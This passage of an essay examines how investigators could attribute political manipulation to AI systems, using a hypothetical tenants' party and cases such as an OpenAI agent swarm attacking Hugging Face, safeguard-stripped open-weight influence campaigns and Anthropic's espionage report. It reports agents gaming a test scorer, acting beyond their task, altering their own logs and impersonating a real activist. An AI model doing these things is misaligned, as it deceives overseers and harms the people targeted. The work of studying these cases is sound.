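An operator can also tell a model what to say about itself. One user in the People's Mojahedin operation had the shared agent study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and told it that it was now that man. It then held political conversations with the activist's contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realise that they were talking to an AI-assisted account. To clear himself, a lobbyist could just as easily tell the tenants' assistant to answer any accusation by claiming that it had acted alone.

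Denials are no better, since an honest assistant and a deceptive one would both deny the charge. A confession is useful if it leads to something the investigator can check. Suppose the assistant says that it added the licensing line on 14 March after reading a particular committee paper. If the edit history confirms this, the confession has helped the investigator find good evidence, which is the history itself.

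Reasoning that a model wrote while making a decision is better evidence than a later explanation, because nobody was asking the model to justify the decision. The reasoning may still leave out what actually drove the decision, and a system that predicts people will read its reasoning may tailor it to them.

### Agents without provider logs

In September 2026, The New York Times reported on agent-run campaigns by the Iranian and Chinese states and two private companies in Israel. All the campaigns used Chinese open-weight models, according to the newspaper's account in The Indian Express. US officials said that in most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards that would normally have stopped the campaigns.

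One of the companies was IntelEye, based in Tel Aviv. According to the Israeli news site Ynet, its co-founder Maor Sellek said that the company had bought about 10,000 social media accounts, that agents had operated about 1,000 of them, and that the model itself had chosen the topics and texts. He described the work as defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, and conceded that the company should have told the platforms. A spokesman for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, called the operation an apparent coordinated attempt to create inauthentic accounts on several platforms. Meta said that its automated systems had removed most of the accounts.

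Sellek and Meta may both be right, because Meta's rules cover fake accounts that work together, whatever their purpose. Neither statement settles who directed the campaign. People at IntelEye bought the accounts, picked the model and gave it control. If the model then chose every topic and every word, it went well beyond drafting and perhaps as far as choosing tactics. But Sellek did not say what the company had told the agents to achieve. An instruction to get as many replies as possible would naturally produce heated comments about an election, even if the model favoured no outcome.

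The known details of the posts fit that reading. The Jerusalem Post reports that some supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him, and that the agents left comments to boost engagement, with little success according to Sellek. A system aiming to help or hurt Netanyahu probably wouldn't have posted on both sides. A system aiming to set Israelis against each other might have, but so might one with no political aim.

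Sellek's account would be easy to check if IntelEye published the agents' original instructions and a sample of their reasoning. IntelEye may be the only possible source for these, because the only logs of an open-weight model are those its operator keeps. Platforms record posts and the connections between accounts, which can help trace a campaign to a company but cannot show what the company asked for. This obstacle is likely to last as long as capable open-weight models are available. A firm that really had ordered a campaign might also be tempted to blame the model, since outsiders would have no logs to contradict it.

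Even the degree of autonomy is disputed. The Times of Israel's *Israeli firms among those experimenting with AI-powered social media bots* identifies the Iranian campaign as one that the news site Axios had already covered. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), the source of the Axios story, describes 35 accounts that posed as Americans, shared anti-Republican memes and had some 79,400 followers. The officials described agents that acted by themselves, whereas Meta wrote that human "operators" produced the content, "some of which was AI-generated". Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* judged the tactics not especially novel. US intelligence may have seen something that Meta did not, or the officials may have been describing several campaigns together. Meta also said it had not yet seen malicious groups use agents extensively at scale.

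Iran set the aims under either description. The descriptions differ on how many people it took to pursue them, which shows that even investigators with privileged access can disagree about how much the AI did in what seems to be the same network.

### Moltbook

The same uncertainty applied to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. People could read it, but only agents were supposed to post. Within days, people were sharing screenshots in which agents appeared to found a religion and discuss how to talk without humans watching. Some readers took this as a sign that the agents had developed their own aims.

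The security firm Wiz then found that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person using a script. A striking post could have come from an agent acting on its own, an agent whose owner had told it what to write, or a person pretending to be an agent.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to use timing to distinguish posts that agents made on their own from posts that their owners prompted. The software behind most of the agents woke them at regular intervals to check Moltbook, so an agent left alone posted on a regular schedule, and an owner's prompts made its timing irregular. None of the six viral episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent, and at least half began with accounts whose irregular timing suggested human involvement. After the site went offline for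 44 hours, the accounts that seemed to have human help came back first, which supports the method.

Timing can show only that nobody prompted a particular post. An agent with a steady rhythm might be following a personality file where its owner wrote "start a religion". Anyone who knew of the test could also schedule prompts to match the rhythm. As with the tenants' party, an investigator would need the agent's instructions and memory to show that a religion was its own idea. Those were on the owners' computers or with the companies that supplied the models.

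### The Hugging Face attack

In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators established that AI agents had made important decisions without being told to. OpenAI had the agents' instructions, their messages to one another and their written reasoning. Hugging Face had a separate record of what the agents did on its systems.

OpenAI had the logs but did not at first know what was in them. According to the chronology in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous agents had attacked it, and OpenAI got in touch to ask whether OpenAI was affected too. On 19 July, OpenAI connected a breach of its own systems with the tests it had been running. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI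 realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI took a week from the end of the attack, and needed a comparison of two sets of records, to recognise its own agents.

The public account then changed several times. In late July, Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction while OpenAI offered seven bullet points, according to the headline of Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. On 30 July, Hugging Face corrected its statements about third parties to make clear that the maintainers of the hacking test the agents were taking had played no part in OpenAI's use of it, according to Dubach (2026), *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The apparent number of attackers rose from one or two agents to roughly 700 when outside researchers published their findings on 26 August, according to the Washington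 Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. An accuser who had published a confident account in July would have named the right culprit but got many of the details wrong.

Those outside researchers were two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI-safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They examined the agents' messages to one another and about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning.

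They could establish which agents were directing others because the records showed who wrote and who received each task, so they didn't have to infer direction from similar behaviour. One agent handed out hundreds of tasks, about a tenth of all those given while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that originated with it, sometimes through other agents. An investigator would want the same kind of evidence about the assistant of the tenants' party.

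The transcripts are also evidence that no human ordered the attack. OpenAI had told the agents to solve hacking exercises, each in isolation, and many agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, then joined in anyway. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, because those with impossible exercises wanted to trick it into passing them. An employee who secretly ordered the attack would have had to put the order in the agents' inputs, and it would probably have appeared in some of the 1,300 transcripts.

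This makes the attack an extreme case of a loose brief. The agents chose the target and organised the work against the wishes of the company that ran them, but they were trying to pass a test the company had set. If the tenants' assistant had wrecked the housing coalition because someone asked it to double the party's membership, the public would have good reason to blame the assistant for the method. People could still disagree about whether the party had acquired a new aim or only a ruthless assistant.

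OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from cuts they mark in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They needed a third visit because the earlier transcripts were incomplete. Because there was so much material, they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also succeeded in altering the records in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, though only on a small scale. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted the investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as American air-crash investigators.

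The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to go further, tracing misbehaviour to the training runs that encouraged it and checking whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months. An inquiry into a political movement would have to examine the AI's training, because a secret loyalty and a misaligned aim can produce the same messages and reasoning.

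The attack lasted days, and the agents did nearly all their planning in writing on systems that OpenAI controlled, but the tenants' party made its decisions over six months, partly in conversations that nobody recorded. If the party's assistant was an open-weight model on a computer in its office, that computer may hold the only copy of the instructions, and anyone with the password could have rewritten them. The investigator might then be able to prove from the officers' phones that the assistant proposed the whole two-year plan, but not whether anyone had told it to.

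## Publishing the finding: accusers, evidence and official verdicts

Suppose instead that the tenants' party's assistant ran on an AI company's servers, and the company kept complete records. The investigator finds in them that the assistant added the line about AI licensing to its own memory, apparently without being told to. This convinces the investigator, but the party's members haven't seen the records, and many will take the charge as an attack on their party.

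Egloff, in *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia*, distinguishes sense-making, or establishing what happened, from meaning-making, or trying to influence how other people interpret it. The investigator has done the sense-making. Meaning-making involves deciding who will announce the finding, how much evidence to show, and how much certainty to claim.

### How much certainty to claim

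Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, argue that attribution comes in degrees. In their framework, the Q Model, investigators ask how an attack worked, then what its overall design reveals about the attacker, and finally who was responsible and why. Uncertainty usually grows from one question to the next. Analysts can learn from log files how an intruder entered a network, but to find the motive they have to form hypotheses and test them.

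Suppose the investigator of the tenants' party is 95 percent sure that the assistant's advice decided the party's course. If it did, the investigator is 80 percent sure that no person chose the assistant's aim. If both are true, the investigator is 70 percent sure that the assistant was really trying to prevent licensing and not just repeating a slant from its training. The probability that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 53 percent. A headline announcing that a rogue AI runs the tenants' party would therefore be only slightly more likely to be true than false, even though each step sounds well supported. The investigator should publish the three findings separately, each with its own level of confidence, so that the party cannot discredit the strongest by refuting the weakest.

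Rid and Buchanan recommend that writers use intelligence analysts' terms, such as "likely", to mark how sure they are. They think readers will trust a report more if its writers admit what they do not know. Vague wording, however, can hide what they do not know. Pamment and Smith (2022), in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, criticise undefined phrases such as "Kremlin-backed". The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake accounts, did not belong to the Russian government, though it probably acted on the government's behalf. Writers needed a phrase for that connection, but readers could easily take "Kremlin-backed" to mean that the Kremlin gave the orders. "AI-driven party" would mislead in the same way, because it could mean anything from an AI drafting leaflets to an AI setting the party's aims.

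### The disclosure dilemma

Pamment and Smith classify evidence by kind and by who holds it. Technical evidence covers digital traces such as IP addresses, behavioural evidence covers how accounts act, and contextual evidence covers what they publish and who benefits. Some evidence is public, some is held by companies, and some is secret government intelligence. Accusers must also assess whether blaming someone is proportionate and what legal or political trouble may follow. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2024) adopts this framework and grades findings from low to high confidence.

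The public rarely sees the best technical evidence, because companies and governments hold it. Anyone can see that the tenants' party changed its position and that AI companies benefited, but only the provider can know who edited the memory file. Asking who benefits can also mislead, since whoever runs an operation can make it look like someone else's work.

The investigator has good reasons not to publish the provider's records. They contain the officers' private conversations, which may include the treasurer's questions about her divorce. Rerunning the assistant's decisions requires the model, which is a trade secret. Explaining how the company noticed the slanted advice would help the next operator or misaligned system avoid detection. If an employee leaked the records, the details might identify that employee.

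If the investigator announces only the conclusion, people will believe it only as far as they trust whoever announces it. Suppose the interior ministry announces that an AI system directs the tenants' party, and two listeners each gave this a 10 percent chance beforehand. One thinks the ministry would say so in 90 percent of cases if it were true and in 1 percent if it were false. Her likelihood ratio is 90, and she becomes 91 percent sure. The other, a party member, thinks the ministry would make the same claim about any troublesome rival, and would do so in 60 percent of cases even if it were false. His ratio is 1.5, so he ends at 14 percent. If they could check the evidence themselves, their conclusions would depend much less on their opinion of the ministry.

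Pamment and Smith doubt that the holders of sensitive data will ever publish much of it. In one of their worked examples, an intelligence service cannot reveal its evidence without losing access to the suspects' computers. Social media companies cite their users' privacy and the need to protect their detection methods, though Pamment and Smith think the companies exaggerate the legal constraints when it suits them. Pamment and Smith would settle for accusers explaining better how they reach their conclusions and how confident they are.

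Rid and Buchanan are more optimistic about disclosure. They argue that publishing details makes an accuser more credible, lets other experts improve the analysis, and helps potential victims defend themselves. In 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, hinted in a speech that Iran had attacked the Saudi oil company Aramco, but offered no evidence. In 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, describing six victims and when the thefts took place. Rid and Buchanan think these details made the government more credible, even though it withheld most of the forensic evidence.

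Publication also warns the culprit. When the security firm Kaspersky exposed a hacking operation called Careto, the operators dismantled it within an hour. An AI system that reads the news might change its advice just as quickly, so the investigator should copy the model, its memory and the logs before publishing.

Some ways of publishing avoid part of the dilemma. If the four officers are unwitting, they can release their own conversations after removing the private parts. The company can publish a cryptographic hash of the full logs, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. If a court opens the logs two years later, it can use the hash to check whether anyone has edited them since the announcement, but not whether they were genuine in the first place.

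### Who makes the accusation

None of the likely accusers has both full access to the evidence and no interest in the outcome.

| Accuser | What it can see | What it may gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Instructions, replies and memory files on its own service, but little of what happens afterwards | Sales, reputation and the threat of regulation |
| Social media platform | Login data and links between accounts | Advertising income and access to foreign markets |
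| Intelligence service | Intercepted messages, informants and company records under warrant | Its sources, and its standing with the government |
| Court or prosecutor | Whatever it can compel, which a defendant can then challenge | Independence, where politicians control appointments |
| Journalists | Leaks, interviews and public records | Readers, and the risk of a libel suit |
| Academics | Public posts, plus any data that a company shares | Publications, and continued access to the data |

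An AI company that blames its own model is admitting something against its interest, which is some reason to believe it. If it blames a lobbyist instead, it is clearing itself, so outsiders should ask for more evidence. The party's opponents might want to publish either finding, so the investigator should be wary of letting them announce it.

Several accusers who agree may all be relying on one source. Pamment and Smith examined 59 reports on influence operations by 24 organisations. Only 19 made their own attribution, while 26 cited someone else's and 10 added evidence to someone else's. In many cases a platform had told selected researchers about accounts it was about to remove, and the researchers then looked for public evidence to support the platform's conclusion. They did not always find it. The analysis firm Graphika once wrote that it could not independently confirm a platform's attribution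 to Russian military intelligence. Researchers who depend on a platform for such briefings are unlikely to criticise it. If the AI company briefs three universities about the tenants' party and all three endorse its finding, the public may have little more evidence than before.

Governments sometimes know who is responsible and choose not to say. *Disinformation, Deterrence and the Politics of Attribution* (Hedling and Ördén, 2025) argues that political risk shapes these decisions as much as technical capability does. Before Germany's 2021 election, a disinformation campaign with links to Russia targeted Annalena Baerbock, the Greens' candidate for chancellor, but German officials did not publicly blame Russia. Hedling and Ördén think the officials probably feared deepening the country's divisions, since some of the sexist attacks on her came from within Germany. During the Covid-19 pandemic,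 European governments let the EU's diplomatic service accuse Russia and China, which spared each government a domestic quarrel. These cases cannot prove what motivated the officials, but they give the investigator reason not to read a government's silence as a sign that the tenants' party is innocent.

Egloff concludes that public attributions give a skewed picture of cyber conflict, because political, commercial and legal constraints affect which ones appear. He wants universities to be able to challenge them. *The Law & Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* argues that legal standards should govern public accusations against states. Either reform would help with an accusation against an AI system, which may not be able to defend itself.

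### Anthropic's disclosure of November 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using Claude to break into computer networks. Anthropic based the accusation largely on its own records, and outside experts attacked it within days. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The company estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. Smith (2025), in *Anthropic says it ‘disrupted’ what it calls ‘the first documented case’*, reports that Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state was behind the group.

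Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations recognise the same attacker. University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that defenders therefore could not tell whether the group had attacked them too. It contrasts the report with a recent US government warning about Chinese espionage, which included detailed indicators. One consultant called the report "90% Flex 10% Value", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, and a researcher called it a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. So Anthropic's admission that criminals had misused its product earned it little trust, because critics saw the admission as an advertisement for the product's power.

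In an interview for CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, explained why the company blamed China. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the likely goals of China's security ministry. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he could not reveal everything, and that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with organisations that had agreements with it.

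The office hours are weak evidence because a careful impostor could keep the same hours. The overlap in infrastructure could be much stronger evidence, but the public could not examine it. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they had private ones. She suggested they wanted to be noticed. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

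The critics showed that Anthropic had published too little for outsiders to check its conclusions, but they did not show that the conclusions were wrong. Their doubts about how much Claude had done by itself were partly a dispute about wording. Klein told CyberScoop that people had built the system that directed Claude and reviewed its output between stages, and that "most autonomous" was a relative term. The press also overstated the claims. CyberScoop reported that the group had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, when roughly 30 had been targeted.

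The tenants' party investigator could avoid some of these complaints by publishing something like an indicator. The announcement could quote the exact line about licensing from the assistant's memory and tell other organisations where to look for it. If a housing charity finds the same line in its own assistant's memory and did not put it there, it has confirmed part of the finding without seeing the party's records. If nobody else finds the line, the finding about the party may still be true, but the assistant is less likely to be working through many organisations.

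### Russian interference in the 2016 US election

Several official bodies examined Russian interference in the 2016 US presidential election, and American officials had far better access than Anthropic's critics. On 7 October 2016, a month before the vote, the US government blamed Russia for stealing emails from American political organisations. President Obama did not announce sanctions until 29 December. In an assessment published on 6 January 2017, the intelligence agencies concluded that Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to undermine faith in the election and damage Hillary Clinton. The CIA and the FBI also had high confidence that he had tried to help Donald Trump win, but the National Security Agency had only moderate confidence.

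The public version left out the supporting intelligence to protect sources. Special counsel Robert Mueller gave more detail in 2018, when he charged 13 Russians and three companies over a social media campaign, and 12 Russian military intelligence officers over the hacking. He concluded in his 2019 report that Russia had interfered "in sweeping and systematic fashion", but did not establish that Trump's campaign had conspired with Russia. A Senate committee with a Republican majority also found that Russia had interfered.

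One of the accused companies, Concord Management, hired American lawyers and demanded to see the evidence. In March 2020, shortly before the trial, the Justice Department dropped the charges against Concord. Prosecutors argued that the company was using the case to obtain sensitive information about American investigations. A jury would have been an unusually credible judge of the social media evidence, but the government decided that the risk of revealing such information was too great. Pamment and Smith note that 40 percent of the pages in Mueller's report also contained redactions, and that the section on influence operations was the most heavily redacted. They warn that redactions can make strong evidence look weak.

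The public divided along party lines. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of July 2018, 84 percent of Democrats and 32 percent of Republicans accepted that Russia had tried to influence the election. Mueller had brought his charges by then, so respondents had more to judge by than an official verdict alone. But many Republicans probably took the finding as an attack on Trump's victory.

Obama had held back partly because he did not want to seem to be helping Clinton, according to Hedling and Ördén. Despite the delay, the finding became a partisan issue. Trump questioned whether Russia had interfered at all, including beside Putin in Helsinki in 2018, and also blamed Obama for failing to stop it.

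In 2025 Trump's second administration reopened the assessment. A CIA review criticised it for being rushed and for claiming high confidence that Putin had wanted Trump to win, but did not dispute that Russia had interfered. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, accused Obama's officials of a "treasonous conspiracy". She released documents in which analysts had concluded that Russia had not changed the result by hacking election systems. This did not contradict the 2017 assessment, which had not claimed that Russia altered any votes. In August 2025 the attorney general ordered prosecutors to begin a grand jury investigation into how officials had produced the assessment.

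The argument over Putin's motive thus became an argument about whether the interference had happened, although the evidence for the motive was very different from the evidence for the interference. Someone accusing the tenants' party runs the same risk if they announce the assistant's advice, which the logs record, together with its hidden aim, which the investigator has to infer. An official finding can also lose its backing when a new government takes over the agencies that made it.

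### Romania's annulled presidential election

Romanian officials acted much faster. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had polled in single figures and declared no campaign spending, came first in the presidential election with about 23 percent. On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence documents about the campaign. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, and a user who had paid $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu. They also reported more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election systems. The agencies inferred that a state was involved and pointed to similar Russian operations abroad, but they published no record of an order or payment from Moscow.

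On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the election, two days before the run-off and four days after it had validated the first round. It cited undeclared campaign funding and the non-transparent use of digital technologies and AI. These were breaches of the campaign rules, so the court could annul the vote without deciding who had organised the breaches.

Two weeks later the Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced the money for one of the TikTok campaigns to the National Liberal Party, a mainstream governing party with its own candidate. An agency working for the party had paid influencers to describe an ideal president without naming anyone, and people in the comments suggested Georgescu. The declassified documents had compared this campaign to a Russian operation. The party said it had ordered a neutral campaign and that someone else had turned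 it to Georgescu's advantage.

This discovery does not clear Russia, which could have exploited a campaign that Romanians paid for, and it leaves the other accounts and payments unexplained. But the payment record removed one of the clearest examples in the documents and corrected what the agencies had inferred from resemblance. If the officials had waited, they might have found the payment first, but they would have risked letting a president be elected through a campaign they believed to be illegal. Rid and Buchanan warn that political events can move faster than an attribution.

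The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, responded in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections on classified intelligence alone, because the public cannot check it. The European Court of Human Rights rejected Georgescu's case because the right he relied on covers legislative elections, not presidential ones. The Romanian authorities barred him from the new election, which Nicușor Dan won in May 2025.

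Prosecutors investigated the TikTok payments as possible electoral bribery. In September 2025 they charged Georgescu with plotting with a mercenary leader to cause violent unrest after the annulment. He denies the charge. They also accused Russia of a long campaign to manipulate Romanians online. The charge against Georgescu concerns his alleged conduct after the vote, so even a conviction would not show who directed the TikTok campaign before it. The court's ruling took effect immediately, but it came before the evidence on who directed that campaign.

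### Whether independent examiners would help

AI companies promised in 2026 to give independent examiners access to their systems. Such an examiner could have checked Anthropic's evidence against China without publishing it. For the tenants' party, an examiner could compare the conversations that the officers released with the company's own copies, and rerun the assistant's decisions without giving anyone else the model. The public would still have to trust the examiner's verdict, but the examiner would have less to gain from it than the company.

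How much an outside review helps depends on its terms. OpenAI limited what the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face attack could examine and publish. An examiner of the tenants' party would need to be free to choose which records to examine and to publish without the company's permission. They would also need a guarantee of continued access after an embarrassing finding, because a company that has only promised access can withdraw it.

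Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can demand access to it. Under the act, the risks that the most capable models may pose include harm to democratic processes. The experts could test whether a model's advice is slanted against licensing, but they would need a general secretary's records to learn what her assistant told her.

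Giving examiners routine access to such records would be dangerous. Party officials discuss strategy, donors and rivals with their AI assistants, and a government that chose the examiners could use them to spy on the opposition. It would be safer to require either the consent of the people who had the conversations or a court order limited to named accounts and dates. Unwitting officers have a reason to consent, since they would presumably want to know whether their assistant had deceived them. If they refuse, a judge would want to see other evidence before ordering access, such as the licensing line turning up in a charity's assistant.

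The American public stayed divided even though members of both parties on the Senate committee saw classified evidence and endorsed the main finding, so access alone would not have settled the dispute. The tenants' party might therefore do better to appoint one of the examiners itself. If that examiner began by defending the general secretary but agreed with the charge after visiting the company's offices, the party's members would have a reason to believe it that no ministry could give them.

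## When the accusation is dismissed as a conspiracy theory

Suppose the investigator publishes the finding that an AI assistant turned the tenants' party against AI licensing, and the general secretary calls this a conspiracy theory. According to premise 5 of the pessimistic argument, opponents can dismiss anyone who makes the charge this way. The secretary can give this reply without discussing the assistant's memory file or the reruns. It may not persuade anyone, though, and whether it should depends on what the investigator has to assume to keep believing the charge.

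### Theories that need more and more distrust

The secretary is right in one sense of "conspiracy theory". The philosopher M Dentith defines a conspiracy theory as an explanation of an event that cites a conspiracy as a main cause, and a conspiracy as a group of agents working in secret towards some end. A charge that an AI system steers a party through proxies who know they are acting for it fits this definition. If none of the proxies know, the system arguably has nobody to conspire with, but few listeners will care about the difference.

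Brian Keeley's *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999) gives what is probably the best-known argument for distrusting such theories. As time passes and no convincing proof appears, the believer has to suppose that the plotters fooled or recruited the first official inquiry, then the journalists who checked the inquiry, then the experts who advised the journalists. Eventually the believer distrusts so many people and institutions that little is left to base any belief on. Keeley accepted that some conspiracy theories are true, as in the Watergate scandal. He also didn't object that they are unfalsifiable, because a detective, unlike a physicist, has to allow for planted evidence and so can reasonably keep a theory when some evidence points away from it.

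Suppose the AI company, an outside examiner and a court's expert each look for signs that the assistant steered the tenants' party, and find none. If the charge were true, each would have a 30 percent chance of missing the signs. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three would miss them is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent. Someone who had thought the charge 50 percent likely should now think it less than 3 percent likely. To keep believing it, they would need a separate explanation for why each of the three had failed.

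The calculation changes if all three read the same logs and the assistant had altered them. One deception would then explain all three failures, and the same person should still give the charge a probability of about 23 percent. This possibility is not absurd, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did alter some of their own records. An accuser who suspects tampering should ask for a check that does not use the logs, such as a comparison with the officers' phones. If that check also finds nothing and the accuser starts to suspect the phones, Keeley's objection applies.

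Dentith and other philosophers known as particularists reply that people should judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence. Even if most such theories are false, that is weak evidence against one supported by documents, and dismissing them all would protect real conspirators. The Socialist Revolutionaries made this mistake when they put Burtsev on trial for accusing Azef. Burtsev's charge would also have done well by Keeley's standard, because he had to distrust only one man and could suppose that the rest of the leadership had been deceived. He also needed fewer assumptions as new witnesses supported him.

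### When missing evidence counts

People imagine that a very capable AI system could erase every trace of itself, so an accuser who finds no trace can say that the system is even more capable than they feared. Any result then seems to support the charge, which weakens it. Burtsev's charge against Azef did not have this weakness, because nobody thought that Azef, though clever, could erase every trace of himself.

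Under probability theory, if finding a trace of the AI system's involvement would make the accusation more likely, then looking properly and finding none must make it less likely, though perhaps only slightly. The accuser may be able to explain why there is no trace, but the explanation can only make that drop in likelihood smaller.

A gap in the records is different because it can be a trace of AI direction. Suppose that the assistant's logs have an unexplained gap in the week of a major decision in 20 percent of AI-directed parties and 2 percent of ordinary ones. For someone who gave the charge a 10 percent chance beforehand, finding such a gap would raise it to about 53 percent. But 80 percent of AI-directed parties and 98 percent of ordinary ones would have complete logs, so finding complete logs should lower it to about 8 percent. An accuser who treats a gap as evidence for the charge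 therefore has to treat complete logs as evidence against it. If the provider deletes all its logs after thirty days, a gap is equally likely in both kinds of party and isn't evidence either way.

### What the label does

Politicians often dismiss allegations as "conspiracy theories", but the label made no detectable difference to belief in two experiments reported in Michael Wood's *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (2016). In the first, 150 people judged how likely a list of historical and speculative claims were to be true. Some saw the claims labelled "conspiracy theories" and others saw them labelled "ideas". In the second, 802 people read a news article that called claims about a fictitious political scandal either "corruption allegations" or "conspiracy theories". Wood had expected the label to reduce belief. He suggested that it didn't because films and television have made conspiracy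 theories seem romantic, or because people now use the term for ordinary suspicions of corruption.

Karen Douglas, Jan-Willem van Prooijen and Robbie Sutton (2022) asked whether the label "conspiracy theory" causes disbelief or results from it. They found no good evidence that it causes disbelief, but people were more willing to use the label for a claim they already found hard to believe. By this account, most of the tenants who repeat the secretary's phrase had already rejected the charge.

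Neither set of experiments tested a claim as strange as an AI system secretly running a party. They also measured belief, and the label may have more effect on what people are willing to say. In a 2018 study by Anthony Lantian and colleagues, people who imagined publicly defending a conspiracy theory expected others to think badly of them and exclude them. So a journalist who finds the investigator's evidence convincing might still avoid the story.

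*AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks*, a speculative forum post, goes much further and claims that governments deliberately arrange for ridiculous people to voice a true idea so that respectable people avoid it. Its author puts the probability that this happens above 70 percent, but relies on examples that have simpler explanations, since true ideas attract foolish supporters without anyone's help. An AI system could easily try this tactic by running hundreds of accounts that accuse every party in the country of taking orders from a machine. The investigator's finding would then look like another of these accusations. Wood's results give some reason to doubt that ridicule alone would defeat it, but the false accusations would also make the one with evidence harder to find.

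### Calling true evidence fake

The secretary may go further and say that the logs are forgeries. Because people know that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can more plausibly dismiss real evidence as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend.

*The Liar's Dividend*, by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real scandals involving politicians, then read responses that the researchers had written. In some responses the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in others the politician tried to rally supporters by accusing opponents of inventing the story. Both kinds of response raised support for the politician, even among people who did not share the politician's party, and both worked better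 than apologising or staying silent.

The tactic worked against written reports of a scandal but had little effect when participants saw a video. This is a problem for the investigator, whose best evidence consists of logs and edit histories. Filming the evidence may not help much either. The experiments predate widespread realistic AI video, and people who now see fake videos every week may be more willing to believe a politician who calls a real one fake.

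The secretary would probably deny the logs whether or not they were genuine, so her denial is weak evidence. A published hash would show whether anyone had changed the logs since the announcement. An examiner chosen by the party could compare them with what the officers see on their own screens. The secretary could still call the logs fake, but undecided members would have evidence to weigh against her word.

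### How false alarms discredit true ones

People also have good reason to distrust accusations of hidden control, because many earlier ones were wrong. Automated detectors of fake accounts caused some of these errors. Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer, which many researchers had used to count bots on Twitter, on 4,134 accounts that they knew to be bots or people. It often mistook people for bots and bots for people, especially when the accounts were in German, and an account's score could change enough over three months to reclassify it.

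Even a better detector can flag more people than bots when bots are rare. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 accounts supporting the tenants' party are bots, and that a detector catches 90 percent of bots and wrongly flags 5 percent of people. It will flag 90 bots and 495 people. An accuser who published the list would be wrong about 85 percent of the names on it, and those 495 people could prove that they aren't bots.

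Hamilton 68 had a related problem. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund, launched this online dashboard in August 2017 to track what was being posted by about 600 Twitter accounts that it said were linked to Russian influence efforts. The Alliance kept the list of accounts secret. Some were accounts it thought Russia controlled, and others belonged to people who repeated Russian themes for their own reasons. Journalists often ignored the difference and reported that "Russian bots" were pushing whatever topic the dashboard showed.

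Twitter's staff worked out which 644 accounts were on the list and concluded that many belonged to genuine users, a lot of them American conservatives. The public learned this in January 2023, when the journalist Matt Taibbi published the staff's internal emails. The Alliance replied that it had never claimed Russia controlled every account and had tried to correct reporters who said so. That defence is partly fair, but outsiders could have caught the mistake years earlier if they had seen the list. Russia had run fake accounts during the 2016 election, and people who wanted to deny this now had a real error to point to.

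### China and American data centres

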